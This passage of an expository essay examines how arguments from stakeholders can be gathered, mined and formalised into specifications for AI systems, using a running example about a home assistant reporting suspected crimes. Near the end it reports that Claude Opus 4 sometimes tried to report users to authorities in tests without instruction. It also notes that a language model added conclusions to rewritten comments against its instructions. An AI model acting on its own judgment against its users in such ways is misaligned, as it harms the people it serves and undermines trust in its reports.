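The participants could trace the debate, but they didn't understand how the platform reached its conclusions. They hardly used the extensions and based none of their decisions in the debate on them. They said they didn't really understand the semantics or feel in control of which arguments appeared. One participant who did experiment with the extensions was frustrated that adding supporting arguments couldn't make up for an unanswered attack, because they expected reasons for and against to be weighed, which is closer to gradual semantics.

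Long arguments also cluttered the screen, the layout changed between stages, and people couldn't easily see which attacks and supports a vote had added. Some found the process slow, while one felt too rushed to present their best arguments. Better design could fix most of these problems, but probably not the confusion about semantics.

### Do drawings and explanations help?

*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) reports a larger experiment with 98 master's students in Belgrade. All the students read short sets of arguments and rated how strong each argument was, but only some also saw the graph. One of the principles tested, *anonymity*, requires arguments in matching positions in the graph to get matching ratings, whatever they are about. In five comparisons between differently worded disputes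 with the same graph, 49% to 74% of the students who saw the graph complied, against 7% to 49% of those who saw only text.

So the drawings made people's ratings more consistent with the theory, but didn't necessarily improve their judgment. Anonymity requires people to rate B and C equally, because each attacks A and both attacks and is attacked by its own reply. The maker, who distrusts the detector but accepts the exception in the promise, has a good reason to rate B higher, and a drawing might encourage the maker to overlook that reason.

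*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* reports a follow-up study that only partly replicated the result. Graphs again improved compliance with some principles, but not with the newly tested ones, including simple reinstatement. Every dispute tree depends on reinstatement, since the replies have to restore the argument they defend. A short tutorial improved performance on several principles, and asking people to draw the graph themselves also helped. A consultation might therefore do better to have stakeholders build a small graph than to hand them a finished one.

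More elaborate explanations may also be less welcome. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, mention earlier work in which clinicians sometimes preferred fewer explanations, and text over graphics. They add that research generally suggests a sweet spot between an explanation's complexity and its usefulness. In their own study, eight physicians assessed explanations of diagnoses, each limited to two features of the case to keep it easy to follow. Even the dispute tree for A contains two objections and two replies. But people don't always prefer the explanation that helps them find errors.

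Outcomes are harder to understand and contest when the argument graph is large. Vesic and colleagues used at most four arguments per graph because non-experts struggle with larger ones, and the reporting example already has five. ArgSolve can compute extensions for about 150 arguments within a second, far more than its users could read. Dispute trees also grow quickly. If every argument on the winning side has three attackers, three rounds of objections and replies produce a tree with 79 entries. A dialogue is more manageable because a stakeholder can ask for only the reply to their own objection. *Visualizing Extensions of Argumentation Frameworks as Layered Graphs* (2024) proposes a clearer way to draw extensions but leaves user testing to future work.

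### Who made the choices?

A readable explanation can still leave out the most important decision, such as the choice of voting method. On ArgSolve, the host can preview the result of each voting method before choosing one. In Dickie's worked example about a council's construction project, the host requires three votes out of four, and the residents overrule the treasurer's advice about costs. The final graph shows which attacks and supports survived, but not which would have survived under another method.

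Liao and colleagues want the Jiminy advisor to explain its recommendations because stakeholders don't necessarily know what the others have contributed. In the smart speaker example, Jiminy could explain that the speaker reported the threat because the law outranks the user in such cases. This explanation describes the computation accurately, but the user would then ask who decided that the law comes first, and the argument graph doesn't include that information.

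A drafter could publish who chose the semantics, the voting method and the priorities, why they chose them, and what verdicts the main alternatives would have produced. For the reporting clause, a few lines could state that grounded semantics leaves A undecided, that three of the four preferred extensions reject A, and which person or body chose the fourth. Stakeholders could then challenge that choice without having to understand the rest of the graph.

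## Can arguments about values be collected at scale?

In the reporting example, somebody wrote just five arguments. If a government asked the public whether home assistants should report suspected crimes, it would receive thousands of comments, many of them unclear, repetitive or off topic. Someone would have to turn these comments into a graph before applying any semantics.

*Argument mining* is the automatic extraction of arguments, and the relations between them, from text. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult, with no robust solution yet, but notes that language models are opening up new approaches. Building a usable argument graph takes six steps: gathering statements, extracting the arguments, merging duplicates, labelling which arguments attack or support which, assigning scores, and asking participants to correct the graph.

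### Do people give reasons?

In 2019 France held a national consultation, the Grand Débat National. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026), in *The GDN-CC Dataset*, analysed answers to the consultation's closing questions, which asked whether people had anything to add. They started with 355,000 contributions and kept 240,000 after dropping duplicates and anything shorter than 30 characters or longer than 600. The upper limit kept the work manageable, but it may have removed some of the best-argued contributions.

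Five annotators who specialised in political science marked up 1,231 of the contributions. They classed 58% of the passages as proposals, 21% as feelings or observations, and 21% as premises, meaning reasons or evidence. Language models trained on these annotations then found 301,000 points in all 240,000 contributions, 62,000 of them premises. So at most about one point in five came with a reason. The models may have missed some premises, since even the annotators often disagreed about whether a passage was a premise or an observation.

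A graph built from such comments would contain many positions and few arguments. Improving the software wouldn't recover reasons that nobody wrote down, but researchers could revise the questionnaire to ask for them.

### Extracting the arguments

Software finds the separate points in short comments about as consistently as people do. Researchers usually measure extraction with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found, and has a maximum of 1. Lequeu and colleagues counted two passages as matching if they overlapped by at least half. Under that rule, pairs of human annotators scored 0.72 to 0.77 against each other, GPT-4.1 scored about the same against the annotations, and a small French model trained for the task reached 0.82.

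Arguments are harder to extract from longer texts. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) tested a step-by-step system with GPT-4.1 and two GPT-5 models. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and scored 0.76 for finding the component claims. The table shows its results on two standard datasets, where a passage counted as correct only if it matched the human annotation exactly.

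| F1 score | Medical abstracts | Student essays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the passages | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Finding which passages are linked | 0.21 | 0.004 |
| Finding the links when people have already marked the passages | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Best earlier system, finding the links unaided | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Exact matching treats a misplaced word as a complete miss, so these scores exaggerate the problem. But Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the graphs varied considerably between runs, so two drafters could run the same software on the same comments and get different graphs. The researchers suggest generating several graphs and keeping the most coherent, but someone would have to judge coherence. Benchmarks can also hide how hard it is to find where an argument starts and ends. *ArgBench* (2026), for example, simplifies its evaluation by assuming that each unit of argument is one sentence.

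Many comments make sense only in context, so the software also has to rewrite them. Lequeu and colleagues examined 100 rewritten comments that annotators had corrected. In 72% of the errors, the language model had added analysis or a conclusion that the commenter never gave, although its instructions forbade this. For example, it might add a reason about trust to a comment that says only "keep the police out of my house". A small model trained on the corrected examples largely avoided this problem, making such additions in 2% of its rewritten comments, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1. The small model's most common error, in 12% of cases, was misunderstanding the comment, usually by oversimplifying it.

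Rewriting everything in one style helps keep an argument graph from favouring people who write well. Lequeu and colleagues cite evidence that clarity of writing is related to socioeconomic status. They acknowledge that rewriting can also remove sentiment and nuance.

### Merging duplicates

The French data yielded 301,000 points, or about 45 billion pairs. No one can check every pair for an attack, so the drafter has to group similar points first. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) describes how Bhatia and Sukthankar use clustering and language models to turn comments from the consultation platform Polis into a tree of issues and positions.

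Duplicates also distort the strengths that gradual semantics compute. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in debates between language models. The system converts each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards a new argument if its numbers are too close to those of a sibling or an argument one level up.

The filter could go wrong in a public consultation because similarly worded statements can disagree. For example, it might discard "The assistant's error rate is not low" as a repetition of B' (the assistant's error rate is low), which it directly denies. Discarding duplicates also loses the number of people who made the point, unless the drafter records it separately.

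In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to give paraphrases similar scores. This makes the scoring more consistent, but ten paraphrases of one argument would still count as ten arguments under DF-QuAD.

### Labelling the relations

Cunningham and colleagues tested how well language models identify attacks and supports in debates from the European Parliament. Experts in EU politics classified 481 pairs of arguments as attack, support or neither. Two experts judged each pair, and they agreed on 76.6% of the pairs.

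| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% |
| Qwen3 30B | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on eight other argument datasets | 21% |

If each label were independently 74% likely to be right, the chance of getting all six attacks in the reporting example right would be about 16%. False arrows are also a problem in a large graph, because most pairs of arguments are unrelated. With 1,000 arguments, wrongly linking 1% of the pairs would add about 5,000 arrows.

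Experts disagree about almost a quarter of the pairs, so even the stronger models released since this test can't determine what participants meant.

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) lists other common failures. Models are sensitive to prompt wording, match arguments to the wrong claims, and miss implicit criticism. For example, a model could miss that "my daughter rehearses crime dramas at home" is an objection to automatic reporting, because it mentions neither reporting nor errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) found that GPT models classified arguments better than Llama and DeepSeek models, so the choice of model also affects the graph.

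Some systems restrict which way the arrows can point. Cunningham and colleagues let speakers' arguments attack the proposals or earlier arguments, but not later ones. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, also allow attacks only on earlier arguments. This is natural for a transcript, since nobody can answer a speech they haven't heard. However, it removes mutual attacks, which changes the reporting example completely under grounded semantics:

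| Order of the arguments | Grounded extension |
|---|---|
| No restriction, as in the original graph | empty |
| A, then the objections B and C, then the replies B' and C' | {A, B', C'} |
| A, then B' and C', then B and C | {B, C} |

The assistant reports if the replies arrive last, but the case for reporting fails if the objections arrive last. In an online consultation, people could therefore win by submitting their arguments just before the deadline.

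### Assigning scores

Many systems use a language model to score each argument's strength. Alfano and colleagues adjust this score by how predictable the argument's wording is to the model, given the preceding text. Suppose two arguments both score 0.6, and one is the most predictable in the debate and the other the least. If the average predictability is halfway between theirs, the first argument's score rises to 0.9 and the second's falls to 0.3.

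Predictable text isn't necessarily a good argument, and the adjustment would tend to penalise a reason nobody else had thought of, such as the danger that alerting a household poses to someone living with a violent partner. Alfano and colleagues tested their method on ten short debates they created themselves, so it is unclear how it would treat such arguments in a real consultation.

Freedman and colleagues train the scores so that the resulting graph correctly classifies claims known to be true, false or uncertain. This is reasonable for checking facts, but a dispute about whether safety matters more than privacy has no known answer to train on. A drafter would have to supply the answer that the consultation was supposed to find.

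### What debate predictions measure

Han and colleagues' method keeps track of who said what. A language model takes each speaker's perspective in turn and writes one argument for or against the claim. At the next level, it writes one supporting and one attacking argument from each speaker's perspective. The model then scores the arguments and arrows, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength.

Han and colleagues compared this with asking a model directly and with ArgLLM, an earlier method that generates arguments for and against a claim without organising them by speaker. The table gives accuracy for graphs with two levels of arguments.

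| What the system had to predict | Direct prompting | ArgLLM | Speaker-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply changed the view of the person who started an online discussion | 68.5% | 61.2% | 70.9% |
| Whether the side in favour won a debate on DebateArt | 70.2% | 63.8% | 76.6% |
| Whether the affirmative side won a debate in a Chinese dataset | 58.3% | 51.7% | 67.9% |
| Whether the side in favour gained more audience support | 59.0% | 48.6% | 60.0% |
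| Whether the petitioner won at the US Supreme Court | 77.0% | 65.2% | 81.0% |
| What Wikipedia editors decided about an article proposed for deletion | 97.4% | 83.6% | 97.8% |
| Overall | 74.38% | 64.64% | 78.41% |

With one level of arguments, ArgLLM reached 65.69% and the speaker-based method 78.32%, so the second level made little difference.

Much of the improvement came from the claim's starting score, or *prior*. A separate decision model set the prior by reading the debate and estimating the answer before the graph was applied. That model alone was right 76.99% of the time, so adding the graph raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. With a neutral prior of 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.75%, barely better than direct prompting. The graph helped most when the decision model was unsure. When the model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors but introduced 33.

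A prior makes sense when the task is to predict who won. But in a consultation on whether the assistant should report, the prior would be the model's own view on that question, entered before anyone's arguments are considered. A drafter should therefore use the neutral setting, even though it was less accurate here.

The formal calculation seemed to help. Accuracy was 78.41% when DF-QuAD computed the result from the graph, scores and prior, compared with 75.07% when Han and colleagues gave a language model the same inputs and asked it to judge the result.

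However, these tasks don't measure whether the graph represents the speakers. The model may develop reasons from its own knowledge, and at two levels every speaker gets three arguments, no matter how many points they made. An invented argument can improve a prediction if it resembles what persuaded the audience, but in a specification it would attribute a view to someone who never expressed it.

### How summaries lose the opposition

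A drafter might ask a language model to summarise the debate first, to avoid building a huge graph. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on two European Parliament debates. They built one graph from each transcript and others from summaries by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, then compared the strength of each proposed provision across the graphs.

The summaries kept only 19% to 53% of provisions on the same side of 0.5 as in the debate. In one case, a provision on better regulation had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, which indicates slight opposition. Its strength rose to 0.89 in the Haiku summary, which kept three supporting arguments but only one attack. The Sonnet summary kept more of the opposition, and the strength was 0.54. A standard measure of similarity in meaning didn't reveal the difference, since it scored all four summaries between 0.82 and 0.84.

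Under the 0.5 test, a small change can flip the result for a provision that starts near the threshold. Some differences may also be labelling errors, because Cunningham and colleagues used Haiku to build the graphs. But opposing arguments are visibly missing from the summaries themselves. A summary that dropped the objections to a clause on reporting would make the public seem to agree.

In the same study, none of the provisions belonged to any preferred extension, whether the graph came from the debate or from a summary. A drafter who mines a large debate and then applies preferred semantics may be left with no clauses.

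### Returning the graph to participants

Participants could catch many of these errors, but they can't check a graph with thousands of arguments. A more realistic check would show each person their original comment, the rewritten version, and the few arguments it attacks or supports. They could then say whether the software had added a reason they didn't give or labeled an objection as support. Someone would still have to decide how to treat participants who don't reply, since not replying doesn't mean they approve.

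In the French project, the rewritten comments were corrected by annotators rather than by the citizens who wrote the originals. Participants are easier to ask while they are still present. *Guided Sensemaking* proposes an agent that extracts claims and their relations from a group's discussion and shows them as a graph. Participants' corrections can still be wrong, because people often miss attacks even between short, clear arguments.

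### Methods that don't use attack graphs

In Collective Constitutional AI, participants propose principles and then vote on a subset of them (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, *Beyond Preferences*, 2026). Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the exercise in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans, who submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis. The organisers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, selected from the rest those with broad support across groups of voters, and rewrote them as a constitution for training a model. Huang and colleagues (2024) reported that the resulting model was less biased than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and mathematics tests.

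Voting on statements is much easier than drawing arrows between arguments, and it shows how many people agree. But people could endorse both "protect users' privacy" and "report serious danger" without saying which applies when they conflict. Alssadi et al. (2026), in *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, also point out that platforms like Polis don't formally evaluate how much of the range of arguments a debate covers.

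*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduced moral graph elicitation, which collects values instead of statements. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI system should respond to a difficult request and helps them describe the value behind their answer. Other participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would have become wiser. These judgments form the arrows of the *moral graph*, so an arrow means "wiser than" instead of "attacks".

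The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction with the process, not how a model trained on the graph would behave. Also, someone who disagrees with a "wiser than" arrow has no specific objection to answer, unlike someone who disagrees with an attack.

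Grounded Constitutional AI, by Bell and colleagues, comes closer to using arguments. It starts from two existing datasets, one of annotators' reasons for preferring one AI response to another and one of survey answers about how AI should behave in general. A language model rewrites each entry as one or more principles. A clustering algorithm then groups similar principles, and the model summarises the most central ones in each group.

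Reasons matter because a choice alone is ambiguous. In one example, a user says they have a "flurk" in their "glooben", and an annotator prefers the longer of two requests for clarification. The annotator thought the shorter one sounded dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice might infer that the annotator likes detail.

Bell and colleagues selected ten principles, five from each dataset, and compared them with ten from an earlier method that infers principles from choices without seeing the reasons. Of 51 people who compared the two constitutions, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people, who rated the principles individually, showed no clear preference on most measures but rated the earlier method's principles as slightly fairer.

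The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because only the new constitution drew on the general survey. Safety and fairness came up far more often in that survey than in the annotators' reasons, and every response that cited safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution. People may have preferred the new constitution because of this broader material.

The constitutions affected behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the new model's responses and 37% of the other's. The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and social bias.

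However, the method discards disagreement. It ranks the survey-based principles by how closely the statements in a group resemble one another, as a rough substitute for consensus. A small group that uses similar wording could therefore outrank a large group whose wording varies. Bell and colleagues say these scores aren't valid expressions of support, and that stakeholders should discuss and ratify a constitution before developers use it.

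### Asking for the missing reasons

A dialogue can elicit what people leave out of their comments. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) proposes *inquiry dialogues*, in which a person and an AI system work out together what follows from the facts and the person's values. Unlike in a persuasion dialogue, where each side tries to win, either side may attack its own arguments, and both may contribute premises to the same argument.

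The system would use *argument schemes*, which are templates for common kinds of reasoning, and *critical questions*, which test arguments that use those templates. For example, one scheme has the form "in these circumstances, this action will achieve a goal and so promote a value." If the regulator uses it to argue for reporting, one critical question is whether the circumstances are as described, which leads to B, the objection about jokes. Another is whether the action harms a different value, which leads to C, the objection about confidentiality.

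The system can also point out inconsistencies. If a user says that everything at home must stay private but also wants planned assaults reported, the system can ask whether they meant to include an exception. This would address the missing reasons and unspoken exceptions that weaken public comments.

The 2024 paper is a research plan with illustrative conversations and no experiment. In preliminary checks, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found that language models could classify arguments by scheme and explain their choice, but confused similar schemes, as human annotators also do. The same three researchers tested models' understanding of schemes in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues cite that work as evidence that smaller models do worse than larger ones. Recognising schemes is one skill the dialogues need, but testing it doesn't show whether people end up with a more accurate account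 of their values.

A system by Tessler and colleagues finds common ground in groups of five citizens by repeatedly asking for their feedback, but Lequeu and colleagues consider such controlled settings difficult to scale up. Inquiry dialogues might scale more easily because a model can interview many people at once, but its choice of questions could steer their answers. If it asked every user about victims and none about wrongful reports, it would collect sincere but one-sided arguments. The organisers would need to publish the questions along with the answers.

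### Where argumentation helps

Argumentation improves the start and the end of this process. Critical questions can draw out reasons that people leave out of an open comment box, and a formal semantics combines the finished arguments in a way that others can repeat. A graph is also easier to correct than a summary, because a participant can dispute a single arrow.

In the intermediate steps, argumentation mostly shifts the difficult judgments rather than removing them. Someone still has to decide whether two comments make the same point, whether one undermines the other, and how much each matters. In argument mining, a language model makes many of these decisions, and the system's designers influence them through the prompt, the similarity threshold and the scoring method. Voting on statements avoids most of these decisions, but someone still has to merge and select the statements.

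A drafter could combine the approaches by using votes to find the few clauses people seriously dispute and building graphs only for those. A clause with six arguments has 15 pairs, few enough for participants to check every one.

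## How do accepted arguments become rules an AI system follows?

An extension is a set of accepted claims, but an assistant also has to respond when it overhears something the group never discussed. Suppose the group accepts {A, B', C'}: the assistant should report suspected crimes (A), its error rate is low (B'), and the promise of confidentiality has an exception for serious danger (C'). A developer could write these arguments as a rule, have the assistant consult the graph in each case, or use them to train the assistant.

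### Writing the extension as a rule

A is the only argument for an action, but B' and C' each become a condition in the rule, because without these replies the objections would defeat A. The resulting rule is that the assistant reports a suspected crime to the police if its alarms are reliable and the crime involves serious danger.

This rule is narrower than A, which covers all suspected crimes. C' counters the confidentiality objection only where the danger is serious, so it gives no reason to report marijuana in a teenager's room. The abstract graph doesn't show this difference because it accepts or rejects A as a whole. A drafter who copied A into the specification would authorise reports that the accepted reasons don't justify.

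B' also needs rewording. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a real threat, and the assistant catches every threat but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other conversations. A million conversations would then produce about 100 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about ten in eleven alarms would be wrong even though the assistant's overall error rate is only 0.1%. The objection about jokes (B) concerns alarms, so the condition should too, for example by requiring a recent audit to have found 95% of them correct, though no argumentation semantics determines that threshold.

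| Are the alarms reliable? | Is the danger serious? | Label of A | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | in | reports |
| no | any answer | out | does not report |
| any answer | no | out | does not report |
| yes | unclear | undecided | follows the default |
| unknown | yes or unclear | undecided | follows the default |

The graph doesn't contain a default for cases of doubt, so the drafter has to add one. Not reporting fits the graph, in which the burden of proof is on reporting. So that the regulator knows which sentence to challenge, the rule could state the default explicitly: "If either condition is in doubt, the assistant does not report."

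Other extensions lead to different rules even when the assistant's conduct is the same. The maker's {B, C'} gives a ban on reporting that ends once the alarms are reliable, while the user's {B', C} gives one that lasts until the promise changes.

### Reconciling software requirements

Software engineers also have to turn conflicting demands into one specification. ArgRE, in which language-model agents negotiate requirements, computes an extension and keeps the accepted proposals and revisions as requirements. It leaves out accepted criticisms, since an objection isn't something to build. Cheng and colleagues trace a dispute over how long a self-driving car may take to combine and check its sensor data:

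| Argument | Attacks | Grounded label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety agent: allow 500 milliseconds | none | in |
| 2. Efficiency agent: that is too slow, and the limit must be 30 | 1 | out |
| 3. Safety agent: a quick check within 30, and a thorough one within 500 for anomalies | 1 and 2 | out |
| 4. Efficiency agent: the thorough check must not hold up planning | 3 | out |
| 5. Safety agent: a new design with a background check and a fallback | 3 and 4 | in |
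| 6. Efficiency agent: accepts the new design | 2 | in |

The original proposal is reinstated because both arguments attacking it are defeated. Argument 5 defeats the intermediate draft, and the efficiency agent's acceptance of the final design defeats that agent's first objection. Cheng and colleagues treat the reinstated proposal as a record of the original intent, which a later step merges into the final requirement.

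The same pattern could do harm in a rule on reporting. Suppose the first draft covers all suspected crimes and the user objects. The second draft covers only serious danger, and the third adds human review, after which the user withdraws the objection. That could reinstate the first draft. Although an argument should recover when its attackers fail, a superseded draft should stay rejected. The simplest fix is to make each new draft attack all the earlier ones.

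ArgRE also dropped requirements that official standards call for. In five case studies, its output covered 84.7% of the applicable clauses, while a version that merged the agents' demands without a graph covered 98.2%. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to requirements that lacked a complete defence in the graph. A drafter would have to check the accepted set against the law separately.

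Three raters gave ArgRE's justifications 4.32 out of 5 and the version without a graph 3.07. But for that version they saw only the final requirements, so the comparison mostly shows that they rated some explanation higher than none.

An earlier study, *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Argumentation-Based Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* by Murukannaiah, Kalia and colleagues, tested people instead. It starts from a method in which an analyst lists beliefs and counts how many are inconsistent with each goal. It adds argument schemes, whose critical questions prompt the analyst to look for missing beliefs, and scores for how strongly the analyst believes each argument. In the paper's example, a city can afford extra security on trains or at hotels, but not both. Three initial beliefs favour hotels, but after the critical questions bring out further beliefs, trains score 0.63 and hotels 0.15.

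Twenty students then tried a version that included airports. Of the ten who used argument schemes, seven put trains first, while the other ten split evenly between trains and airports. The students who used schemes also stated more of their assumptions but took longer. The groups were small and the evidence was fictional. More importantly, the study measured agreement between analysts, who can agree on a conclusion that the stakeholders reject.

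### Consulting the graph at run time

If the assistant keeps the graph, as the Jiminy advisor does, its conduct can change without a new rule or more training. For example, if an audit finds that the alarms have become unreliable, B' fails and the assistant stops reporting. But the assistant still has to recognise whether a danger is serious, and Jiminy's problems with ties and predictability remain.

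Language models can apply written principles at run time without a graph. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model answers with the principles in its context, then scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each one. If any score falls below a threshold, the model criticises and revises the answer. The method reduced rare but serious violations, and Bell and colleagues conclude that models are better at spotting violations than at avoiding them on the first attempt.

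However, separate scores don't settle a conflict between principles. If one principle protects confidentiality and another requires the assistant to prevent serious harm, reporting a threat may score badly on the first, and staying silent may score badly on the second. The principles need to include the exception that C' supplies.

### Turning arguments into a training signal

*Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022) uses argumentation to learn more from a small number of human preferences. Each argument is a *trajectory*, a record of an agent's moves through a maze. Two trajectories attack each other if they are ever more than a set distance apart at the same step. Since every attack is mutual, the preferred extensions are the largest groups of trajectories that stay within that distance of each other.

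People compared some pairs of trajectories. The method used their answers to rank groups of trajectories, then applied the ranking to pairs nobody had compared, which expanded the 100 human preferences into a set of 4,115. A reward model trained on this set learned to predict which trajectory in a pair was better.

| Preferences collected | Accuracy without argumentation | Accuracy with argumentation |
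|---|---|---|
| 100 from people | 79.8% | 84.7% |
| 200 from people | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| 4,115 simulated | 89.5% | 95.4% |

Agents trained on the fixed sets of preferences also moved through the maze better with argumentation. But performance got worse when the researchers repeated the whole cycle with new trajectories.

The method doesn't help much with disagreement between stakeholders, because an attack in it means only that two behaviours differ. Reporting a joke and reporting a real threat might look almost identical as behaviour, and the method includes no argument for why one is wrong. π-NoCCHIO, the simulated taxi system, is closer to what a drafter needs, because its penalties depend on stakeholders' arguments about norms.

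Developers can also train a model on the written rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Constitutional AI does this. A model criticises and revises its answers using a randomly chosen principle. A judge model then compares pairs of answers, again under a randomly chosen principle, and the developer uses its verdicts for training. A drafter should therefore put an exception in the same principle as its rule. Otherwise the judge could receive "keep users' confidences" without the exception for serious danger.

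### How developers write specifications now

Anthropic's first constitution was, in He and colleagues' words, an "ad hoc list of rules" that its developers chose for research. The 2023 version for Claude drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a long document that explains much of the reasoning behind its guidance.

OpenAI's Model Spec changed in a similar direction on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its updated chain of command sets out which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates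 Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

A chain of command settles a conflict between a developer and a user by rank, without comparing their reasons. A guest the assistant overhears isn't in the chain and has to rely on the values of harm minimisation and care. Where the spec's text is ambiguous, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* directs readers to the preamble, which is much more general than a record of the objections to a particular clause would be.

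The Model Spec also gives guidance through examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't help with difficult cases. An argument graph could help find more useful examples, because a case in which two preferred extensions support different conduct is likely to be difficult.

No major developer appears to have reported using formal argumentation to write its specification. OpenAI describes using values, ranked instructions and examples, and Constitutional AI uses principles and model judgments. Neither approach involves a graph of which arguments attack which, or a semantics for deciding which arguments to accept.

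### Leaving disagreement in the text

A proposal from November 2026 would record disagreements in the specification itself. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, want publicly run AI projects to revise their constitutions regularly with citizens' help, and to give each provision one of three labels:

- *Settled*: deliberation has produced a text without material objections.
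- *Contested*: a disagreement has survived informed deliberation, belongs to a constituency and not just to individuals, and concerns values instead of facts. The constitution then prints a main version and one or more minority versions, with who proposed each and why.
- *Underdetermined*: the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because countries' laws conflict.

In the reporting example, the dispute about the detector doesn't qualify as contested because it is factual, but the dispute about the promise probably does. The constitution could include the regulator's rule and the user's ban side by side, much as an argument graph can have two preferred extensions.

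Minority versions would make later revision easier and show whether the same group lost every time. But the assistant would still need a way to decide what to do. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that a model could present several views, follow the main version by default, or defer to a human. Presenting several views works for a question about ethics but not for a decision on whether to call the police.

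Beltoft and colleagues tested the process only in simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. Filling those seats would be the hard part in practice, since each stakeholder may regard the others as the bad actors.

### One rule, several readings

Even a settled rule can mean different things to different readers. He and colleagues mention that, in tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly told it to. They suggest that a model could read a principle such as choosing what is "less risky for humanity in the long run" as a reason to report users, but acknowledge that a causal link is hard to draw.

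To test how consistently models interpret rules, researchers reworded 56 rules from Claude's 2023 constitution and had five open-weight models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree in more than half the conversations. For two of the rules, one on equal treatment and one on desiring only humanity's benefit, they failed to agree in over 85%.

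These figures make disagreement look greater than it is, because a conversation counts as a failure to agree if even one model differs. If each model independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, all five would agree in only about half the conversations. Many conversations also had little to do with the rule. For example, it is hard to say whether a cake recipe "indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit". A rule with explicit conditions, like the one built from {A, B', C'}, would at least make clear when it applies.

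He and colleagues tried two remedies from law. One was to tell the models how to read a rule, for example narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. This usually increased agreement, but which instructions helped depended on the rule.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. Disagreement among 12 styles of interpretation was measured by *entropy*, which is 0 when all give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. One rule, to "respect everyone's privacy" and several other rights, had an average entropy of 0.345. Changing it to a requirement not to "infringe upon anyone's privacy" reduced this to 0.096. Entropy was also close to zero for four other rewritten rules.

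Readers can agree more and still miss the intended meaning, as He and colleagues point out. The new wording no longer requires actively protecting privacy. It also lacks an exception for serious danger, so a literal reader might consistently forbid the reports that C' was meant to allow.

### Would the recorded arguments help?

Courts can consult the documents a legislature leaves behind, but He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI has no comparable record. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) draws a parallel with judges, who give reasons that guide decisions in later cases. An argument graph could provide both the missing record and reasons to guide later decisions.

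Suppose the assistant hears a drunk guest leaving to drive home. The rule covers crimes that involve "serious danger", but the drafters were thinking of planned assaults. The guest's drive probably falls under the exception if the recorded reason for it is to protect people from death or injury, but it doesn't if the recorded reason is that the terms of service mention only threats of violence. Drafters can also use the record to make amendments. If they learn that the alarms are unreliable, they can look up every clause that depends on B'.

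However, the record may contain both reasons, since people can support one clause for different purposes. He and colleagues observe that vague wording helps legislators agree, because each can expect the reading they prefer. Making everyone's reasons explicit could therefore prevent an agreement that vague wording would have allowed. Participants might also add arguments just to influence later interpretation, which would be easy if the record had the force of law. It seems safer to use the record to resolve ambiguities but not to override clear text.

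Researchers could use He and colleagues' method to test whether the record of arguments helps models interpret a rule as its writers do. One panel of models would get the rule alone, and another would get the rule with its arguments. The researchers would then compare each panel's verdicts with those of the people who wrote the rule. Agreement within a panel wouldn't be enough, because the models could all misread the record in the same way.

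### When the model doesn't follow the text

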